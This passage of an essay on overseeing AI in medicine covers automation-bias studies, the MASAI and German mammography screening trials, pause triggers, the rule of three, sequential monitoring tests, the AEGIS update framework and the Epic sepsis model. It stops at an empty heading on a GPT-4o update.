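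The developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so it may look for evidence that supports its claims and overlook evidence against them. A long document can also make a weak argument seem thorough. Independent reviewers should therefore have the time, expertise and access to look for mistakes, and the authority to reject the case. Even good reviewers can judge only the dangers that someone has thought of, so monitoring should continue after a safety case is approved.

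### Medical AI without an agreed standard

Some researchers think hospitals and patients are adopting AI faster than anyone can oversee it. Clusmann and colleagues reviewed the risks of large language models in medicine for the journal *Nature*. EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden that took part in the review, warns that adoption of these models is outpacing the development of oversight and safety systems.

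Futurism's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* quotes a *Nature Medicine* editorial that finds "no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" before claims about clinical impact count as credible. The editorial says this often leads to premature adoption, and it calls for a common framework for evaluating medical AI.

The view that developers carry the burden of proof has a serious problem when nobody has set a standard for them to meet. A cautious regulator could keep asking for more evidence forever, while a lenient one could accept a study on a few hundred easy cases. Before ordering a hold, a regulator should therefore specify which outcomes the developer has to measure, in which patients, and how good the results have to be.

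In Britain, a national commission on regulating AI in health care received 761 responses to its call for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026. Almost three-quarters of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*. People who respond to such a call may be unusually worried or have something to gain, so the result isn't a reliable measure of general opinion. But BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* also raises doubts about whether regulators can keep pace as the National Health Service moves from small pilots to using AI system-wide.

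Weak oversight alone doesn't justify holding back every medical use of AI. If software drafts a letter that a doctor would read carefully anyway, most of its mistakes are easy to correct. Software that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital is much more dangerous, because a patient wrongly told to stay at home can die, and the hospital may never find out that the patient had asked the software. Before releasing such a system, its developer could test it on past cases with known outcomes and arrange to find out what happens to the people it tells to stay at home.

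## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A test on past cases shows how often software errs by itself. If a nurse is going to review its advice, the developer also needs to know what share of the errors she catches (*c*) and what share of the correct advice she wrongly overturns (*f*). Few studies report both. Most report only how well people and software did together, so readers have to work out the two rates from the totals, which isn't always possible.

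### Teams against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

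The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27 standard deviations). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams seemed to do better than either people or AI alone (+0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance. Most safety reviewers do decision tasks, such as approving a prescription or a scan, so the losses are the finding that applies to them.

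The team's performance also depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the software.

One of the experiments they describe used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks, which allows rough bounds on *c* and *f*.

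| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In both tasks, the AI was wrong on 27 items in 100. With the birds, the team was wrong on 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, the team was wrong on 31, so people must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones, plus one more for each error they corrected. This means *f* was at least 5.5%.

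Most of these systems were older and simpler than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. With these newer systems, teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may change.

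*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and the rest with only their usual resources. Access made no significant difference to the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access had good advice available and mostly failed to benefit from it.

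Reviewers may still be useful despite these findings. If the law or common sense requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone, and people did better with AI.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the clearest estimate, from a study of mammogram readings.

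Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers gave them a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they had written themselves but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The catch rate, meaning how often readers gave the right rating when the suggestion was wrong, was 19.8% for the least experienced readers and 45.5% for the most experienced. The study also gives an idea of *f*, because readers sometimes gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was right. The final error rates below come from putting both into the formula, with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, as in this experiment.

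| Readers | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct suggestions spoiled (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Only the very experienced readers improved on the system's 30%, and their improvement was slight. But a wrong rating on this scale doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

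Two more recent trials used language models. In the first, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors.

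The trial's summary results don't include a catch rate, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the errors did damage only in the three altered cases and that those cases were no harder than the others. On those assumptions, the physicians got about 62% of the altered cases right, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. Some of these correct answers weren't catches, because not every physician saw the bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without AI, so we don't know how many of these cases the physicians would have got right unaided.

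The second trial tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The result is encouraging, but the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect these more easily than natural errors that they would also have made.

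Three errors in six recommendations is also far more than any usable product would make. Frequent errors may make doctors suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share if errors appeared only once a week. But doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with a written case. The model's age matters less here than in the team experiments because the researchers chose the errors, although a newer model's own mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot.

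A cardiology trial had a better result. General cardiologists used AMIE, an experimental medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented findings, in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that overseeing cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often called the hallucinations mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. These specialists were checking claims against a file, which is easier than noticing that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

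The doctors who benefit most from diagnostic software may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood diseases, less experienced doctors diagnosed better with a language model's suggestions, while specialists didn't improve. But biased suggestions removed much of this gain, and having the model reason at greater length didn't fix the problem.

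### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest success comes from Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received.

In the breast-screening trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were told to call the woman back for more tests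 unless the alarm was obviously false.

| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), with false alarms calculated from its totals. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms.

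Some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed anyone, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which show 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is within the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't establish that the new procedure reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

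MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second of two readers for most women, but not that it can replace the first, since a radiologist still read every image. The trial also didn't measure how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught, because no group had AI alone. The software dates from 2021 or earlier. The reading took place at a single Swedish hospital unit where most of the radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, so tired generalists might do worse.

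### When the machine checks the radiologist

A German study shows more of what happens when radiologists and AI disagree. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read every image, and each could choose whether to use an AI viewer.

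The viewer tagged the least suspicious images "normal" before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious images, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had first read the image as clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion. In either case, if one radiologist found an image suspicious, a conference of at least three decided whether to call the woman back.

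| | AI questions a radiologist's "clear" | Radiologists question the AI's "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 alerts shown | 8,032 images sent to conference |
| Women called back | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Women called back per cancer | about 3 | about 95 |

The alerts worked well as a check on radiologists. The radiologists rejected just over half of them, so they weren't simply obeying, and more than a third of the women they called back after accepting an alert had cancer. The second radiologist might have found some of these 204 cancers anyway. Overall, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that screening with AI found 17.6% more cancers without calling back more women.

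The human check on the AI's "normal" tags found far less. Radiologists called back 1,885 women without cancer, equal to about 1.2% of the images tagged normal. This is a fair estimate of *f*. The catch rate, *c*, is unknown because the figures don't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. If *c* were high, few such cancers would be left, but we can't tell from this study.

The tags may have made radiologists less careful. The AI also rated the images in the comparison group, without showing anyone the results. Among the 107,164 images it would have tagged normal in that group, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 23 per 100,000. Among the 154,891 images tagged normal when radiologists used the AI viewer, they found 20, or 13 per 100,000. Automation bias could explain this difference, but so could chance, because there were so few cancers. The two groups of women may also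 have differed, because radiologists chose which images to read with the viewer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the images tagged normal. The increase in cancers found would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, and the number of women called back would have dropped to 15% below the comparison group. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, reading those images is worthwhile only if missing one of those 20 cancers is at least 94 times as bad as needlessly calling back one woman. Many people would say it is. But radiologists' time matters too. At the average of 39 seconds per image set, reading all the normal ones once would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours for each cancer found.

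This is a calculation from an observational study, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Nobody has yet tried the arrangement on these women, and radiologists who know that the software has already removed the easy images might read the rest differently.

### What differed

In the trials with planted errors, doctors could read the machine's answer before forming their own. In both screening studies, radiologists examined the images themselves before seeing where the AI had located a suspected problem. Their first judgment still wasn't fully independent, because the Swedish radiologists could see the risk score throughout and the German ones could see the "normal" tags.

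The screening programmes also gave people and software different jobs. The Swedish software mostly sorted cases for radiologists to diagnose, while the German alerts prompted people to reconsider decisions they had already made. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also differ in other ways. Only three experiments in their earlier analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear gain.

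*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which compares different ways of using AI, also supports sorting. Programmes that used AI to sort images found about as many cancers as before while calling back 11% fewer women. Where AI simply replaced one of the two readers, the change in the number of women called back ranged from a slight decrease to a 90% increase. The worst results came from programmes that called a woman back whenever either the AI or the radiologist flagged her images. That rule makes *f* large by design, because a false alarm from either one is enough to call a woman back.

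The German conferences, by contrast, dismissed about three-quarters of the suspicions that radiologists raised about images tagged normal. Reviewing overrides takes little work when they are rare, and it protects patients from a reviewer who is too quick to disagree with the machine.

Screening is also a favourable setting for human review. The question is narrow, the same radiologists answer it thousands of times a year, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show who was right. A physician who reviews renewals of 190 different medicines gets much less feedback.

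### What an approval rate can't show

Outside medicine, people most often want to know the rate at which users approve an AI agent's proposed actions. The rate alone doesn't show whether users are neglecting their review, though Mitchell and colleagues worry that a high rate often means they are.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 2% of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects the 200 wrong actions and approves the other 98%. A careless reviewer who rejects 2% at random also approves 98%, but she catches only about four of the 200 errors and blocks about 196 good actions.

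The approval rate also depends on what the agent asks about. If it asks permission to open every file, nearly all of its requests will deserve approval. If the developer has it ask only before deleting something or spending money, a lower rate may just mean that the requests are harder to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how people review as well as what they decide. If reviewers spend less and less time on each action while approving just as many, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, they may have stopped paying attention. The German radiologists passed this test. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 seconds for images with no tag, and 99 seconds for those the AI found highly suspicious. But we can tell whether 16 seconds was efficient or careless only by checking whether the radiologists missed cancers.

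To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an organisation needs cases in which it knows the right answer. Suppose a physician can properly review 160 prescription renewals in a shift, and her employer plants one or two errors a day. After about five weeks, she will have seen 40 planted errors. If she catches 30 of them, her catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. That range is imprecise, but the employer learns far more about her reviewing from it than from 6,000 ordinary approvals. The employer must make sure that no planted error reaches a pharmacy.

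### Whether the catch rate lasts

Bainbridge's worry about fading skills also applies to reviewers. If they catch 80% of errors when a hospital introduces a system and 60% two years later, the share they miss has doubled, even with the same software.

Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skills is only distantly relevant here. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but this is little evidence of whether a radiologist will overlook a tumour. The trials with planted errors can't show whether skills fade, since each physician saw only six cases. MASAI can't show this either, because it compared groups of women rather than the same radiologists' unaided reading before and after years of working with AI.

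Comparing doctors' results before and after a hospital adopts AI would be a start, but the patients, workload and staff may also change in that time. A more convincing study would randomly assign some doctors to keep doing part of their work without AI, then test all the doctors without AI a year later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of regular practice as one remedy, so the same study could measure the problem and test the remedy.

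### Designing a better check

The case for having reviewers judge first is good but not conclusive. Both screening studies are consistent with it, and judging first gives an organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before the machine could influence her. But neither study varied the order while holding everything else constant. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

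Selective referral has stronger support, from a randomised trial and from the comparison of screening programmes. It depends on the software identifying roughly which cases it might get wrong. If the software assigned complete confidence to its worst mistakes, those cases would bypass the reviewer, which is a reason to have people check a random sample of the cases that aren't referred.

Limits on workload are sensible, but there is little evidence for any particular limit. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44% and results were no worse, but the trial wasn't designed to test whether less tired radiologists read better. Reviewers' experience seems to matter more than training in the dangers of AI. The physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of such training and still followed bad advice. Very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study caught more than twice as many errors as beginners,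 though still fewer than half of the errors.

### A trial that would settle it

The studies so far leave out at least one of the comparisons that people argue about. Most team experiments with generative AI lack a group with AI alone, and so does MASAI. The trials with planted errors lack a realistic error rate. A better trial would assign real cases at random to five arrangements:

- a clinician decides without AI;
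- the software decides alone;
- a clinician sees the software's decision and approves or changes it;
- a clinician decides first, then sees the software's decision and can reconsider;
- the software decides the cases it is sure of and refers the others to a clinician.

An independent panel that doesn't know which arrangement produced a decision would judge whether it was right and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Prescription renewals would suit such a trial because there are many of them and the panel could check each one before the pharmacy fills it. With that check in place, no patient would depend on the software's answer, so it would be acceptable to include a group in which the software decides alone.

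The trial would have to be fairly large. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 errors, and therefore about 4,000 cases, in each group. In practice it would take more, because decisions by the same clinician aren't independent. The same cases would be enough to estimate *f* to within about half a percentage point, which is close enough to tell whether reviewers are doing net harm. The trial should also run for a year or more, with clinicians tested unaided at the start and the end, because a check that works in the first month may not work in the twelfth.

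If software alone did as little serious harm as any arrangement with a clinician, compulsory approval of renewals would be hard to defend on safety grounds. If clinicians who decided before seeing the software's answer prevented many serious errors that the other arrangements let through, it would be hard to defend removing clinicians or showing them the answer first. If the results varied widely between clinics, the people who want institutions to test their own reviewers before relying on them would have the better case.

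## Can harm be detected early enough to stop?

A trial might last a year, but a clinic may use the software for ten. In that time, patients, drugs and staff change, and the developer may update the software. If the software runs without a person approving each decision, safety depends on somebody noticing when it starts doing harm and stopping it before it hurts many more people.

### The parts of a pause trigger

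A pause trigger needs five parts. The example in this table is invented, for a service that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| An outcome that somebody records | Hospital admissions for bleeding within 30 days of a renewal |
| A baseline | 1 admission per 1,000 renewals at ordinary clinics |
| A limit | 5 admissions in the first 500 renewals |
| A named person who must act | The medical director, or her deputy when she is away |
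| A condition for restarting | An outside physician has reviewed every admission, and the developer has fixed any fault they share |

Health outcomes are often the hardest part to track. Doctronic has to report the bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient who starts bleeding goes to a hospital rather than back to the website. A company that waits for complaints will undercount these outcomes, so the service would need access to hospital or insurance records.

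The baseline matters because some people on blood thinners bleed even when a doctor prescribes carefully. The baseline also takes time to establish. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes software that compared patients' results with those predicted from their risk factors. The predictions were unstable and poorly calibrated when they used only the first two months of data.

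An overall count can also hide a local problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. Counting each of these separately would reveal the problem, but smaller groups take longer to produce enough cases.

The named person must be free to stop the service before anyone knows the cause. At Tyler, Fritz Hager took the Therac-25 out of service before he found the software error. Patients also need an alternative while the system is off, so another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, calls for a defined way to return to an earlier version of the system or to care by people alone. Without a set condition for restarting, the medical director may face pressure to resume as soon as complaints die down, or she may hesitate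 to stop the service because she can't say when it would reopen.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a system has handled 250 cases and harmed nobody. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is about

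3/*n*

If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at 3/*n*. The rule works when *n* is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

| Cases without a harmful event | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
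|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the end of the first and second stages in Utah. If the software seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients would be seriously harmed. The first stage can therefore expose a system that often goes wrong, but it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. After the second stage, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals, so it would take 300,000 to 600,000 renewals to reach 30,000 reviewed cases.

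The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any injury. If people notice only half the injuries, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also assumes that future patients resemble past ones.

Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that an estimate should use everything people know. If thousands of earlier cases with similar software suggested a rate near 1 in 1,000, another 250 cases without harm would be no reason to start taking 1.2% seriously. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule becomes more pessimistic when people combine several risks. If 1,000 patients have no strokes, no bleeds and no allergic reactions, the rule gives a bound of 0.3% for each, or 0.9% in total, although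 the same patients rule out a combined rate above 0.3%.

These objections are good when the earlier evidence is good. But much of what people believe about a new system may come from its developer. AECL estimated the chance of one of the Therac-25's failures at four in a billion, a figure that would have outweighed even a large number of test cases. A regulator can let a developer argue for a lower figure, but should also ask for 3/*n*, because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion.

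### Deciding as the cases come in

The rule of three stops being useful once somebody is hurt. The medical director then has to decide whether two or three injuries are bad luck or a sign that something has changed. If she checks the total every day and pauses the deployment whenever it looks high, she will eventually pause it because of chance alone. A sequential test lets her check after every case while limiting the risk of a false alarm.

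Suppose the normal rate of harm is 1 per 1,000 and an overseer wants to detect a doubling to 2 per 1,000. She accepts a 5% chance of stopping a system that hasn't changed and a 20% chance of missing a doubling.

Each case changes a running score according to which of the two rates explains it better. A harmful event is twice as likely under the higher rate, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A harmless case is very slightly more likely under the normal rate, so it subtracts about 0.001. After *n* cases with *k* harmful events, the score is therefore about

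*k* × ln 2 − *n*/1,000

The stopping limit is ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.77, where 0.80 is the chance of catching a real doubling and 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm.

| Harmful events in the first 500 cases | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | Continue |
| 4 | 2.27 | Continue |
| 5 | 2.97 | Stop |

The score also has a lower limit of ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. If the score falls that far, as it would after about 1,560 cases without an injury, the director concludes that harm hasn't doubled and starts a new count.

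The staff don't need logarithms to use the test. Four events can never reach the limit, because ln 16 is exactly four times ln 2. Five events reach it if they occur within 693 cases, six if they occur within 1,386, and each further event allows another 693 cases.

The test detects large increases in harm sooner than small ones. If harm has doubled, the test needs roughly 5,000 cases on average to reach a decision, by which time about ten patients have been harmed, five more than normal. A service handling 200 cases a day would reach that number in 25 days, but one handling 20 a day would need more than eight months. If harm has risen tenfold, roughly 500 cases are enough. The test is therefore good at limiting the damage from a sudden serious fault in a busy service, but it is likely to be slow to catch a modest deterioration in a small one.

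A director who can't tolerate false alarms has to wait for more injuries. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units in England and Wales, used this kind of test to detect a doubling in the odds of death, with limits of 2.9 for error rates of 5% and 4.6 for error rates of 1%. In the example here, a limit of 4.6 would require at least seven harmful events instead of five.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 1,500 clean cases the score is −1.5, and if the system then went wrong, it would take at least seven events for the score to reach 2.77. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version in which the score never falls below zero, so recent deaths count in full regardless of the earlier record. But such a score will eventually cross any limit by chance, so the director has to choose the limit by how many months she wants between false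 alarms.

The same article shows how to allow for sicker patients by making each patient's contribution depend on the risk of death doctors would expect. In a test for a doubling of the odds, the survival of someone with a 10% risk subtracts 0.095, almost 100 times as much as the survival of someone with a 0.1% risk. Without this adjustment, a hospital that started accepting frailer patients might suspend software that was working well.

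This arithmetic cannot correct for missing reports. If the baseline comes from complete hospital records and the service receives reports of only half of its injuries, the reported injury rate will match the baseline even when the true rate has doubled.

### AEGIS and the two questions about an update

Counting injuries is a slow way to detect harm, partly because injuries are rare. Developers can get an earlier warning by tracking how often a model is right and whether current patients still resemble those in its training data. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) proposes rules for monitoring medical AI this way.

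Most medical AI is locked after approval and doesn't learn from new patients by itself. The FDA now allows a manufacturer to agree in advance on which changes it may make and how it will test them. But Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should lead to an update or a return to an earlier version.

AEGIS separates the decision to release a new version of the model from the assessment of whether the version already in use is still safe. The release decision has four possible results: approve, approve conditionally with closer monitoring, send to clinical review, or reject. AEGIS raises an alarm if the version in use may be unsafe, whatever the decision on the new version. A rejection together with an alarm is the worst combination, because the current version may be dangerous and there is no acceptable replacement.

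The researchers tested the rules on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using past records from 20,336 intensive care patients. They tested every version on the same 4,067 patients and trained no version on them. The rules rejected any version that caught fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. The rules also sent a version to clinical review if it caught fewer than 66%, or if it fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original version's 72.3%.

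| Version | What the researchers did | Sepsis cases caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Added patients from the same hospital | 74–75% | Approve |
| 6 | Added patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Mixed other-hospital data into the training data | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | Distorted the measurements of 100 new patients | 69.7% | Approve, with alarm |
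| 9 | Added clean data | 82.4% | Approve |
| 10 | Corrupted the data of 25,000 new patients | 42.8% | Reject, with alarm |

Version 10's failure shows why the choice of outcome matters. The model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its area under the curve (AUC), a common overall measure of accuracy, was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the original. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. It doesn't measure how many patients score high enough to set off an alert, so a trigger based on the AUC alone would probably not have stopped version 10.

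The decision to approve version 8 is harder to defend, because that version caught slightly fewer cases than version 7, which went to clinical review. In the researchers' comparison, the same rules without the separate alarm would have sent version 8 to review too. Approving a somewhat weaker replacement may be sensible when the current version is failing, but a hospital would want to know that the rules allow this.

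The researchers designed most of these problems to produce particular results, so the table mainly shows that the rules work as written. A better test used real differences between two hospitals. AEGIS gives each batch of new patients a drift score from 0 to 1, based on 34 features of their data. It flagged every batch from the second hospital when batches had 500 patients, but only 11% when they had 200 and none when they had 100. A small hospital might take months to collect 500 suitable patients.

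There were no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%, and perhaps higher, because the researchers drew the batches repeatedly from the same patients. The real difference between hospitals never raised the drift score to 0.90, the level that triggers the more serious alarm.

In a second test, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, the rules rejected the last five of 12 updates. These versions did better on new patients but worse on the fixed test group. If the researchers had tolerated a drop of slightly more than 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rules would have approved all five. A pre-set limit keeps people from changing their minds under pressure, but someone still has to justify it. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their limits as illustrative.

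AEGIS has not yet been tested on a live service. Its drift score detects changes in the patients' data, such as older patients or a different scanner, but not changes in what the data mean. If a new treatment made a certain blood result harmless, the data would look the same, so the score would miss the change and the model's conclusions would be wrong. The framework also needs experts to establish the right answer for each new case, which takes time. The researchers did not measure how much work this would take.

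### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation.

The first large outside test to attract wide attention came three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, in 7% of which patients developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported that the model failed to identify two-thirds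 of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. It therefore missed roughly 1,800 cases in one health system, though doctors may have recognised many of them without the software.

Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. A later paper, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital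 factors*. A good result at one hospital therefore didn't show that the model would work well at another.

Michigan's hospitals had enough data to detect the problem much sooner. The data came from 2018 and 2019, and about 100 sepsis cases would have been enough to show that the model was catching well under half of them. The hospitals saw that many in less than two weeks. But no rule required a hospital to count the cases that the model missed. Doctors notice a false alarm because it interrupts them, but they get no signal when the model misses a case, and nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the software when a patient dies of sepsis.

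In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. It still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied across sites from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

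Many organisations kept using the old version despite better evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using it, compared with 95 using the new one. Some of the organisations using the old version may have had good local results. But a published finding doesn't oblige anyone to act, so it isn't a pause trigger.

The 2026 study also shows how a system can distort the measurement of its own performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels. The cleanest solution would have been to compare both versions while they ran silently, which is much easier before anyone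 relies on a model, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

### The GPT-4o update

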